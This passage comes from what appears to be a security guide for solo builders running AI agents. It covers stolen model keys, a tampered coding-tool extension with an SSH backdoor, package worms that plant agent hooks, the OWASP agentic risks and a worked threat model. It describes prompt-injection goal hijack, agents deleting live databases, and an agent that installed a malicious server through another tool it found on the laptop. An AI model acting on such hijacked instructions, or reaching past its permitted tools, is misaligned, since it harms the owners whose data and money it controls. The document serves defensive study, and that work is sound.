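### Who pays for stolen usage

The account holder normally gets the bill. When the Mexican company asked Google for relief, a representative told it that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, according to TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The company feared that paying even a third of the bill could make it insolvent.

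Google calls this arrangement shared responsibility. Its rationale is that only the customer decides where to put a key, and customers would have less reason to be careful if the provider refunded every theft. But the provider is better placed to notice the theft. If a customer who usually spends $180 a month suddenly spends hundreds of times that, the cause is either rapid growth or a stolen key. A short pause to ask which would do an honest customer much less harm than an $82,000 bill. A default cap at a few times past spending, which the customer could raise, would protect people who have never thought about key theft.

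The reported outcomes vary widely:

| Who lost the key | Value of the stolen usage | What happened about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 | METR owed nothing, because the credits were free |
| The company in Mexico | $82,314 | Google had made no adjustment by 5 March 2026 |
| The developer with the leaked Gemini key | About $6,000 | The refund request was "under goodwill review" |
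| The developer with the leaked Anthropic key | About $650 | A support chatbot couldn't pass the case to a person |
| OpenCode Console users | Hundreds to over $1,000 each | OpenAI said it was refunding its API customers |
| Zeabur customers | No total published | Zeabur's founder promised compensation |

The victims of a breach at another company did better in refund disputes than people who had exposed a key themselves. They had someone else to blame, and they complained at the same time about the same event. The sample is too small to estimate a refund rate, and it is probably biased, because people post on forums while a dispute is unresolved and may not return to report a refund.

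The losses can also be much larger than most in the table. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect billed $25,000 and an organisation billed nearly $1 million for unauthorised use. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against stolen logins, so he has a reason to pick striking cases.

A refund may also come too late. The developer with the $6,000 Gemini bill asked their card company to block the charge, but it no longer could. A builder who earns $1,000 a month might have to pay the bill while the provider considers her refund request, so she should set her cap at an amount she could pay without a refund.

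## A tampered extension delivered as an update

In the autumn of 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to access data belonging to Cursor, which makes the coding tool that PocketOS had used. By 29 October he had placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where developers download add-ons for their editor. Up to 5,000 people may have received it simply by installing or updating a well-known product listed under its real publisher's name.

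### From a supplier's key to a developer's laptop

The attack began at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies. Cursor had saved records of some users' agent sessions and had permission to use them for training. Cursor put these records in a cloud storage bucket and gave Fireworks a key to read it. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, Fireworks exposed that key. The table marks each trust boundary the attacker then crossed.

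| Trust boundary | What let the attacker across | What he reached |
|---|---|---|
| Between Fireworks and Cursor | The key Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Session records, mostly from 2025 |
| Between the records and Cursor's internal tools | Credentials left in a few records | Archived source code, support emails, and credentials that users had sent to support |
| Between the internal tools and the marketplace | Another stolen credential | The cache of extensions that the marketplace serves |
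| Between the marketplace and a developer's laptop | An ordinary install or update | Whatever the developer's own account can open |

The first key was read-only, but the records it could read contained more powerful credentials. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in those records. A customer's credential wouldn't normally give access to Cursor's internal tools, so at least one of the credentials probably came from a session run by Cursor's own staff, though Cursor doesn't say so.

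Cursor first describes discovering the intrusion and then describes the tampered extension, but it does not say when it made the discovery. If events happened in that order, the attacker already had other keys when Cursor revoked the Fireworks key.

The chain of breaches may also start before Fireworks. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second of the company's two October breaches began at a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Cursor doesn't say which breach exposed its key. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security company Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to all of them. Developers couldn't inspect any of these systems, as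 with the keys that OpenCode held.

### What the tampered extension did

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis of the malicious code by Phorion, a Mac security company. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that may log in to the laptop. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which he could connect back to the laptop, and set itself to start again after a reboot.

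It also sent him the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Environment variables are named settings that programs can read, and developers often keep keys in them. The values stayed on the laptop, but he could have used the names to decide which laptops to search first.

The attacker probably couldn't log in to many of the machines. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that he needed a remote-login service, and that the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn it on for most Mac and Windows machines. Phorion also found that an error in the code usually caused it to skip this step on Macs. Neither obstacle protected a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Cursor worked with the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

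Uninstalling the extension leaves the SSH key and the startup scripts in place. Cursor told users to look for a key labelled "svc-telemetry" and, if they found it, to use a different machine to replace every credential the laptop could reach. Its first notice listed only version 2.1.313 of the extension, and the November account added 2.1.312, so a developer who checked only her version number on 30 October could have wrongly concluded that she was safe.

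Phorion reported that the malicious copy was on Open VSX, a public marketplace that supplies Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor says Open VSX never had it, and Ax Sharma of Manifold Security also disputes Phorion's account. If they are right, Anthropic and Open VSX both offered a clean extension, and only Cursor's cached copy was malicious.

In 2025, a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after mistakenly choosing a fake extension. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* says the fake ranked above the real extension in search results. The danger came from a stranger's component, as it did with OpenClaw's malicious skills. In the October 2026 case, the listing was genuine, so checking the publisher's name would have reassured the developer.

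### Why attackers want coding tools

An editor extension runs on the machine that holds the developer's cloud keys and code host login. Paz reports in *CursorJacking* that any Cursor extension could read the model keys and login tokens that Cursor kept in an unprotected database. Cursor replied that users are responsible for defining their own trust boundary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) says the problem remained on 28 April. Cursor's reply has some merit, because any other program the developer runs could read many of the same files, but few people expect a colour theme for their editor to have access to their keys.

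Coding tools also often update themselves, so an attacker who controls an update doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it.

Coding agents' normal behaviour also makes an intruder harder to notice, because they start shells, read configuration files and connect to servers all day. Sharma argues that monitoring software should catch a coding extension that plants SSH keys within seconds. That seems right for such an unusual action, but reading a cloud configuration file would look much more ordinary. Many builders also don't run monitoring software. The developer who lost $500,000 had used only free online malware scanners.

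### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

In May and June 2026, two worms (malicious programs that spread themselves) reached developers through the packages their projects use. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* links the first to the group TeamPCP and reports that it compromised over 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, starting on 11 May. The security company Armor counts more than 400 malicious versions and describes a separate wave on 19 May that hit 317 packages in 22 minutes.

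The worm stole credentials from infected machines. According to Aikido, another security company, the worm then published infected versions of other packages that the victim's account could change. A lone developer who maintains one popular package could therefore spread the worm to thousands of strangers.

Miasma, a variant, appeared on 1 June in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Phoenix Security's *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 96 malicious versions and 116,991 combined weekly downloads for the packages. Securonix (2026) puts the weekly downloads at roughly 80,000 and reports that by 3 June the worm had reached 57 more packages, one with over 408,000 downloads a month. Many package downloads are automated, so the download figures don't measure how many developers were infected.

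Every malicious Red Hat version passed npm's check on who had published it. The check confirms that a package came through a project's authorised release process, but it does not test whether the code is safe. Phoenix Security found that the attacker had used genuine tokens from that process.

On 9 June someone published what they claimed was the Miasma worm's complete toolkit. According to the threat-monitoring company Dataminr, the toolkit targets 15 coding agents, and the worm caused 73 Microsoft code repositories to be disabled. With the code public, other attackers can make their own variants without much skill.

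### How opening a project can run code

Besides the program's code, a project folder can contain settings for the editor and the coding agent. Some of these settings specify commands, called hooks, that run automatically, for example when the folder opens or the agent starts a session. Teams use hooks for routine tasks such as starting a test server.

Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how the worm added a hook to the project's Claude Code settings and an automatic task to its VS Code settings. The worm then ran again whenever the developer started work. Removing the infected package didn't remove the hook.

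A project's instruction file can't run anything by itself, but an agent that follows a hostile one may run commands on the attacker's behalf.

Settings files are stored with the code, so anyone who downloads the code gets them too. The research site OpenSourceMalware found that Mini Shai-Hulud wrote its files into up to fifty branches, or parallel versions, of every GitHub repository the victim could reach. Suppose one founder of a two-person company installs an infected package. When the other founder downloads the latest code the next morning and opens it, the hook runs on her laptop too. Her editor may first show a prompt asking whether she trusts the project, but she would say yes because it belongs to her own company.

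Expel recommends checking for suspicious entries in `.vscode/tasks.json` in the project folder and `~/.claude/settings.json` in the developer's home folder. The project's own `.claude/settings.json` needs the same check because the worm wrote a hook there too. Opening the project in her editor could start the hook a builder is looking for, so she can read the project's two files on the code host's website instead. The file in her home folder is only on her laptop, where she can open it in a plain text editor.

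### Waiting before an update

Tampered releases often last only hours. Cursor's was available for about 11 hours, and the unauthorised Cline release for about eight. A developer who updates her extensions by hand once a week, at a random hour, would have had about a 7% chance of updating while Cursor's tampered release was available.

A rule that accepts only versions more than three days old might have failed in the Cursor case. The attacker seems to have replaced the contents of existing versions, so a version could have an old release date and new malicious code. The rule works better for packages because both worms published new versions and some package managers can enforce a minimum age. The rule still depends on someone else finding the malicious code during the wait.

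Delaying updates also leaves known flaws unpatched. According to the security company Rapid7, Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run hooks from one of a project's Claude settings files without asking for specific approval. A developer who stayed on an old version to avoid tampered updates would have been exposed to an attack much like the one the worms used. Claude Code has had urgent fixes too. The forum post *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* told companies to upgrade to version 2.0.65 or later immediately.

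To compare the two risks using invented numbers, suppose a tool has a 0.5% chance each year of a tampered release that would reach the developer, and someone always discovers the tampering within three days. The tool also has four security fixes a year, and each day she delays a fix adds a 0.01% chance of an attack.

| Delay | Risk from tampered releases | Risk from late fixes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
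| None | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 3 days | 0% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 14 days | 0% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 30 days | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so three days isn't a recommendation. But most of the benefit of waiting probably comes in the first few days, while the harm from waiting keeps growing. The developer can do better than any row in the table by delaying routine updates and installing security fixes at once. She should confirm the fix on the maker's own website first, because an attacker can label a tampered update urgent.

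### Pinning versions

Pinning means telling software to use one exact version until the developer changes it. This protects her from new malicious versions, but she also gets no fixes until she switches to a newer version.

Pinning an extension to a version number alone is weak protection. Someone who set up a new laptop on 29 October and requested version 2.1.312 from Cursor's marketplace could have received the tampered copy. npm's lock file offers stronger protection because it can also record a hash, a fingerprint calculated from a package's contents. If someone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails.

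The lock file has to cover indirect dependencies, the packages that a project's own packages need. A builder who chose ten packages may be running several hundred, and Phoenix Security warns that Miasma could arrive through the indirect ones too.

Developers can also block the scripts that packages run before installation, since Miasma started through such a script. However, Sonar found that one of Mini Shai-Hulud's routes still worked with those scripts blocked, because it used a different kind of script.

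### Moving credentials and isolating projects

If a builder keeps her cloud and payment keys off her development machine, a tampered update has less to steal, even if no one has detected it. She would still need her editor's login and a token for uploading code there. Limiting that token to one repository would stop a worm from using it to infect others. But an attacker with lasting access to the laptop can wait for her to log in to something else, so this defence works best against malware that steals what it finds and leaves.

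A project run in a container has its own file system, so a malicious package installed there can't read the keys in the developer's home folder unless she has shared that folder with the container. A container would have protected most of her credentials from the package worms, but not from the tampered extension if her editor ran it outside the container.

The project folder is usually shared with the laptop, so a worm inside the container can write a hook there. If she later opens the project outside the container, the hook runs with her full access.

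Any credential she puts inside the container is exposed too. Until 31 March 2026, a flaw in Cursor's cloud agents let a hostile web page run code inside the agent's container. Rapid7 says the attacker could then access the credentials and GitHub tokens available to that session.

### Secrets in session records

A session record can include everything the developer typed and the output of every command. A key ends up in the record if she pastes it into the chat, or if the agent prints a settings file that contains it while debugging.

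Cursor says the breach didn't expose the prompts or code of anyone using Privacy Mode. In 2025, about half of Cursor's users had this setting on, by the company's own count (Willison, 2025). It takes a moment to turn on and would have kept a user's sessions out of the Fireworks bucket, but it relies on the company to handle the data as promised.

The Fireworks breaches also exposed AI chats from Notion, a note-taking service. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers reached transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces, and that most of the transcripts couldn't be linked to a customer. But *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.NEWS) reports that the transcripts kept whatever people had typed, including any passwords or keys. Removing names from a transcript doesn't make an exposed key safe, so its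 owner still has to revoke it.

Secrets can also leave the laptop without appearing in a conversation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* describes a test in which the coding agent Grok's command-line program uploaded a project, including its full history and a file the agent had never read, to a bucket for session records. In a test with a 12 GB project, the program sent 5.1 GiB before the upload broke off, while the exchange with the model took 192 KB.

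A project's history keeps files after its owner deletes them, so a key she removed last year may still be there. She should revoke any key she ever saved in the project and keep its replacement outside the project folder. She should also remove keys from logs before sending them to a support team, since the attacker in the Cursor case found some there.

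## How small setups differ from enterprise ones

A bank and an individual builder can run the same agent with the same model. Governments and industry groups write most of their security advice for organisations like the bank, which have staff to carry it out. The threats in that advice apply to individual builders with few changes, but many of the protections require staff they don't have.

### The OWASP list and the MAESTRO layers

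OWASP (2025), an open-source community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The table explains each risk and, where one exists, adds an example from a small setup.

| Risk | What it means | Where it appears in small setups |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Someone else's text redirects the agent | A bug report on a Pacman game, in a researchers' test |
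| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The destroy command at DataTalks.Club |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than its task needs | The domain token at PocketOS |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, skill or package is malicious or flawed | The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs that the owner never meant to run | The hooks that Mini Shai-Hulud left in projects |
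| Memory poisoning | Hostile text persists between sessions | HiddenLayer's test on OpenClaw |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent trusts a forged or altered message from another | Possible with several agents, such as Claire Vo's nine |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Possible in the same setups |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person accepts what an agent tells them or asks for | The testers who approved planted commands |
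| Rogue agents | An agent works against its owner's aims while seeming normal | The known cases come mainly from AI laboratories |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a framework called MAESTRO in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers so a team can look for threats in each layer and between them. The layers are the model, the data, the agent framework, the infrastructure it runs on, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem of other agents and tools.

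In a large company, a different team may look after each layer. A builder controls her data and part of the infrastructure, but for the model, the agent program and the marketplace, she can only choose suppliers and change settings. Builders probably neglect the evaluation and observability layer (the tests and records that show what an agent is doing) most, because the product works without it.

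### The staff that the advice assumes

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with five other agencies. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Ben Broca's agents, which answer his email and grant refunds, would probably exceed those limits.

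The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, added interim advice on 20 August. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes that it covers small organisations as well as large ones. But a small organisation can have forty employees and an IT contractor, making it much better staffed than an individual builder. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the latest US practices, from mid-October, are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents.

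The NCSC wants an organisation to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. This list, carried by New Business, appears to come from a shorter document that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes as a summary of the joint guidance. A person working alone has all five roles, but it is still useful for her to consider who could fill them while she is asleep or on a plane. If a friend should be able to stop the agent at those times, the friend needs a login and instructions beforehand.

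The August advice is to give each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials where possible. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the NCSC counts an agent's logged-in sessions, as well as its keys, as part of its blast radius. A builder can follow much of this advice by creating a separate account for the agent at each service that allows one. She can then revoke the agent's access without losing her own, and the service's log distinguishes the agent's actions from hers.

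**Central logs.** The agencies recommend unified audit logs that agents cannot write to. A builder's logs are scattered among her suppliers, and nobody compares them. However, the suppliers write these logs, so an agent with a narrow token usually can't edit them. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar for relying on such records and treating an agent's account of its own actions as only a claim. The builder should check how long each supplier keeps its logs, because if they are deleted after a week, she can't use them to investigate a theft she discovers three weeks later.

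The joint guidance recommends that organisations plan for incidents and test both their plans and their teams. A builder working alone has no response team to share the work. Revoking keys, restoring data and writing to customers are all urgent, and she has to decide which to do first while under stress.

**Supplier contracts.** techUK (2026), a British trade association, argues that buying decisions are an important point of control because most organisations get AI by purchasing it. A large customer can ask for prompt notice of a breach or a higher limit on the supplier's liability. An individual builder normally accepts the standard terms or chooses another supplier. She can still favour suppliers that offer spending caps and access tokens with narrow permissions, since those protect her without negotiation.

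### The two settings compared

| | Large company | Builder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Spread over many systems and accounts | Often in one cloud account and on one laptop | One command deleted DataTalks.Club's database and the backups its owner could see |
| Identity | Can give each agent its own login | The agent often uses the owner's | The PocketOS agent found a token with its owner's full access |
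| Separation of duties | One person requests and another approves | The same person does both | Only Grigorev could have stopped his agent |
| Detection | Central logs and staff on shifts | Alerts to one phone | A thief used a developer's Anthropic key while the developer slept |
| Recovery | Specialists and rehearsed plans | Whatever backup the owner set up | PocketOS's newest available copy was three months old |
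| Bargaining power | An account manager and negotiated terms | Standard terms and a support form | Grigorev had to buy a support plan before AWS would look for his backup |
| Legal duties | Lawyers and a privacy officer | Many of the same duties, with neither | PocketOS held booking records for other businesses |
| Loss that ends the business | Often many millions | Possibly one bill | A company in Mexico feared that a third of an $82,314 bill would bankrupt it |

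The last row affects how a builder should use the others. A third of that bill is about $27,400, which is less than 0.3% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $10 million. For Troy Johnston's credit-card app, which makes about $3,000 a month in profit, it would take about nine months to earn. A large company can reasonably compare a control's price with its average yearly loss, but a builder also has to ask whether the business could survive the worst single loss, even if the average is low.

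### Threats that shrink and threats that grow

Some enterprise threats nearly disappear when only one person runs the setup. The agencies describe a malicious insider who tells an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does. A builder working alone has no colleague who could do this, but the threat returns with a second founder or a freelancer, and it can outlast the working relationship if that person keeps a shared password.

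Small setups also tend to have less risk of confusing tenants, which are customers whose data sits on a shared system. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested a commercial platform for building agents and found that files survived from one session to the next, which could have let one user see another's files. An agent that works only for its owner can't mix up its users. But a builder who sells an agent-based product to twenty companies has twenty tenants, and she also depends on her suppliers to keep her data separate from other customers' data.

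Large companies worry about staff using agents without approval. The idea of unapproved use means little for someone working alone, because nobody else reviews what she connects. She also knows which agents she has installed, though she may not know all of them once the team has several people.

Mixing personal and business accounts is a bigger problem for individual builders than for enterprises. The laptop that deploys the product may also hold the owner's tax returns and a browser logged in to her bank. The business's agent could expose her personal data, and an agent she set up for household tasks may also reach the business's accounts. A second user account without administrator rights helps because the operating system can keep each account's files separate. A second browser profile under the same user account offers weaker protection because a program running under that account can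 usually read both profiles.

Many companies have one person request a payment and another approve it. A builder working alone does both, so if she asks an agent for a cleanup at 11 p.m., she also reviews it while tired. A delay can partly replace the second person. For example, her payment tool could hold any refund above $200 until the next morning, when she is rested. No study cited here has tested this with agents, but Railway's 48-hour wait before erasing a volume uses the same idea.

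Agents also keep working when their owners are away. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to taking on "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". A builder who works 50 hours a week is away for 118 of the week's 168 hours, so an incident that is equally likely to start at any hour has a 70% chance of starting while she is away. Hiring a second person in the same time zone barely changes this, but pausing the agent's access overnight would help if the work can wait.

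### Breach notification

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how personal data is used must report a breach to its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Where feasible, it must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. These rules have no exemption for small companies, and they can apply to a builder outside the EU who sells to people there. The UK kept the 72-hour rule after leaving the EU.

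The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental loss and destruction, so a breach can happen without an attacker. Suppose a builder finds at 9 a.m. on Wednesday that her agent has deleted 4,000 customer records and that the backup is a month old. She has until 9 a.m. on Saturday to report it, unless she can show that the loss is unlikely to harm anyone. If she can't yet say how many people it affects, she can report what she knows and send the rest later.

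Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on behalf of other businesses, as PocketOS did for rental companies, must tell those businesses about a breach without undue delay. They then decide whether to notify the regulator. The GDPR also requires a contract between the company and each business. A builder needs the same kind of contract with her own suppliers that handle personal data for her, including a model provider that receives her customers' data. Large providers usually offer a standard agreement that she can accept online.

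In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline and a higher threshold for reporting, so a builder should check which version is in force.

All fifty US states have breach-notification laws. California's applies to any person or business that operates in the state and holds certain kinds of computerised personal data. Since January 2026, it has generally required them to notify affected people within 30 days. The state laws mostly cover data obtained without authorisation, such as bank details or passwords, so a deletion like the one in the example might have to be reported in Ireland but not in California.

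A business's size affects its privacy obligations more in some places than in others. Australia's privacy law, for example, has long exempted most businesses with a yearly turnover of A$3 million or less, although health providers and some others have to comply whatever their size.

Poor records make these duties harder to meet. If an intruder had a token that could read the whole customer table, and the builder has no log of what the intruder read, she may have to treat every customer as affected. A narrower token would have reduced both the amount of data stolen and the number of customers to notify.

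### Large organisations with similar losses

METR had formal security controls and a security certification when a thief took its model key. But the key was on a server that one of its researchers ran personally, so the thief didn't have to get past most of those controls. In that respect, the researcher was in the same position as an individual builder, despite working at a well-run organisation.

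IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one harmful incident involving an agent. Large companies run more agents than individual builders do, so they can be more likely to have an incident even if each agent is no more dangerous. If a company has 200 agents and each has an independent 0.5% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A builder whose single agent is ten times as risky has a 5% chance. Nobody has published a comparable survey of builders, so the relative risk per agent is unknown.

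Formal review also catches less than one might expect. Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products and found the same kinds of weakness that researchers had found in open-source agents. One company's logging and monitoring didn't flag the agent's malicious actions because those actions came from a trusted internal service. Its developers had also assumed that a user who tagged an issue for the agent was consenting to anything the agent then did. Two products can't represent the industry, but they show that a review process doesn't guarantee a safe agent.

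Even AI companies with security staff can be slow to detect and disclose incidents. The TechRadar article lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. It also lists a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. The author's company sells incident response, so he had a reason to choose slow examples.

These cases suggest that protection depends less on an organisation's size than on whether a control covers the machine and the credential that the agent uses. A builder with a spending cap on her only key is better protected against a large bill than METR was.

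### What a small setup does better

In an afternoon, a builder can list every system she runs. Large companies may need a registry of their agents, and the agencies advise checking it regularly against the agents actually running.

An individual builder can change things quickly. Florian Roth, who leads research at Nextron Systems, observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. A builder working alone can take her site down, switch hosting companies or cancel a feature without asking anyone, though she has to be awake to respond to an alert.

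Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only routine scanning. Attack agents are cheap enough to study a small company's forgotten subdomains and old code as well, so being obscure protects a builder less than it did. Roth mainly argues for limiting what attackers can reach by removing every port, plugin, long-lived credential and supplier connection that the builder can't justify keeping. CISA's advice on these attack agents also begins with limiting what is open to the internet.

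Removing old access is much easier for someone whose product is six months old than for a bank, which may have a twenty-year-old system that nobody dares to switch off. But small setups accumulate old access too, such as the token that Crane's agent found. Suppose a builder has twelve tokens and each takes ten minutes to replace. The whole job takes two hours, so she could do it every few months and delete any tokens whose purpose she has forgotten. A company with 5,000 credentials would need more than 800 hours at the same pace, unless it automates the work.

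### Shipping the controls with the agent

Gore tested whether developers without security knowledge could get protections along with the agent. He built the protections into the harness, the program that runs around the model. He assumed this kind of user in his design, and no developers took part in the experiment.

He began with Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, both set to allow every action. He ran 23 tests on each, then repeated the tests after adding a filter for hostile content, a scanner for skills, a sandbox, and a rule against deleting files from the shell. A pass earned one point. A mixed result, such as an agent that ignored a hostile instruction but still repeated it on screen, earned half a point.

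The filter reacted in only one of the nine tests meant for it. It also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack and stopped it from working, so Gore dropped the filter. He packaged the other three protections with Pi, a small open-source harness, as SHarD, which can be installed with one command.

| Agent | Score before | Score with protections | Score without the hostile-content tests |
|---|---|---|---|
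| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75% |
| Pi, packaged as SHarD | 52.3% | 78.3% | 100% |

SHarD's perfect score covers 14 tests. SHarD earned four points on the nine hostile-content tests. Gore designed the tests to check whether each protection worked at all, not whether a determined attacker could defeat it, so 100% isn't an estimate of safety. Only two tests covered the rule against deleting files, and Gore acknowledges that an agent can get around that rule.

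One unplanned result is more persuasive than the scores. Before Gore added the protections to Pi, he asked it to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so it searched the laptop, found Claude Code and installed the server there. Gore had left cascading failures out of his tests because he considered them irrelevant to a developer with one coding agent, but this came close to one. A sandbox that restricted Pi to its own folders would have prevented it.

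His setup problems are also evidence for packaging. With network filtering on, Claude Code lost its connection to the model until he allowed an extra domain. He never got the filtering to work on Codex, because it clashed with Codex's own network software. A builder with a product to ship would probably turn the sandbox off rather than spend a day on such faults, as a researcher can.

Tests with SHarD's scanner took about two to eight minutes per skill, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without it, and the experiment can't show whether developers would wait that long. The scanner also depends on an outside company, and the installation command runs a script directly from the internet, which is itself a supply-chain risk. Gore describes SHarD as a research artefact that isn't ready for production use.

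### Safe defaults instead of expertise

Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents have become too complex for typical developers and users to secure. They want researchers to give developers ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a program can start with one simple call, instead of telling them to build securely. They don't test this proposal, but Gore's experiment supports part of it, since three protections worked about as well in a package as when he installed them by hand.

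A study of OpenClaw gives another reason to prefer defaults. OpenClaw lets owners set detailed permissions at several levels, with complicated rules for which level takes precedence. An owner can choose valid settings that don't do what she intended, and an automated audit won't catch the mistake. More options can therefore leave a non-expert less safe.

Defaults also protect builders who never open the settings page, as Railway's delay now does. But vendors don't always choose the safest option, because a strict default makes a product seem broken. A user whose first command fails may leave for a competitor or switch the protection off permanently. As a hypothetical example, a default that prevents 90% of accidents but drives half its users to disable it prevents only 45% overall, less than a milder one that prevents 60% and that everyone keeps. Vendors should therefore measure how many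 people keep a protection on as well as how well it works in lab tests. A common default also helps attackers, because a way past it works on every installation.

Some decisions can't be built into packaged software. An installer can block the folder where cloud keys are usually stored, but its defaults won't cover a spreadsheet called "misc" where a builder keeps her customers' addresses. She also has to choose a second company to hold her backup and decide how large a refund her business could afford to lose. She can make these decisions without security training because they depend only on knowledge of her own business.

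## A worked threat model for a two-person company

Maya and Tom run a website where music teachers schedule lessons and bill parents. Its 300 customers each pay $40 a month, which brings in $12,000 a month, and the company has $30,000 in the bank. The founders are invented, as are all the prices, working times and probabilities in their plan. A real builder using her own figures might reach a different ranking.

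The founders use two agents. A coding agent on Maya's laptop works on the code and the cloud account. An assistant on a rented server answers email in the support mailbox and issues refunds. They set up both in a hurry, with the broadest access each service offered, and are now working through the four questions for the first time.

### What they are working on

Maya and Tom open the settings page of every service and write down each credential that either agent can use.

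| Credential | Scope | What an agent reads with it | Where it can send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host token | Read and write all eight repositories, including the public help pages | Code, and problem reports that anyone can post | Any repository, including the public one |
| Cloud key | Everything in the account: servers, live database and backups | Customer records and server logs | Any internet address |
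| Mailbox login | Read, send and delete | Email from anyone, including password-reset links | Any email address |
| Payment key | Everything, including refunds of any size | Names and payment histories | Money to customers' cards |
| Model key, shared by both agents | All models, with no spending cap | Nothing by itself | The model provider |

The database also holds the names of about 9,000 pupils, many of them children. The table omits outside packages and editor extensions because they need no credential, but they run with Maya's full access.

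Such broad scopes are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The founders therefore can't count on an agent to avoid using permissions it doesn't need.

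### What can go wrong

For each credential, the founders ask what would happen if the agent made a mistake with it, if a stranger's text took control of the agent, or if a thief had a copy. They ask the same about each outside component. One such component is the MCP server that Tom downloaded, which the assistant uses to send email. A server of this kind, postmark-mcp, had 15 clean versions before it began secretly copying every email to an attacker, according to a developer who blogs as codeshrew.

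After merging similar answers, they have seven threats, which they rank by expected yearly loss, the chance per year multiplied by the cost.

| Threat | Chance per year | Cost | Expected yearly loss | Could it cost over $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent deletes the live database and its backups | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | Yes, if they can't rebuild the data |
| A tampered package, extension or mail tool steals keys or data | 2% | $60,000 | $1,200 | Yes |
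| A hostile email makes the assistant forward private data or a reset link | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| The assistant issues wrong refunds | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | Yes, since three months of charges come to $36,000 |
| The assistant sends one customer's details to another | 30% | $1,000 | $300 | No |
| The coding agent publishes private code | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | No |
| A thief uses the model key | 3% | $6,000 | $180 | Yes, without a cap |

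The $20,000 for a deletion includes $9,000 for rebuilding records from an old export, emails and payment histories, which takes 150 hours at $60 an hour. Refunding half a month's fees adds $6,000. Losing ten customers, who would each have paid $480 over the next year, adds $4,800.

The probability estimates are much rougher than the cost estimates, because nobody has published yearly accident rates for companies like this one. The founders therefore treat $1,200 and $1,000 as equal, but they are fairly confident that deletion matters more than a stolen model key.

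### The price of a backup

The founders consider a daily backup in a second cloud account, with a key that neither agent can reach. Setup would take four hours, and a test restore every three months would take half an hour. Storage would cost $10 a month.

- Expected loss without the backup: 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 a year
- Expected loss with it: 10% × $2,000 = $200 a year, for an outage and a day's lost changes
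- Saving: $1,800 a year
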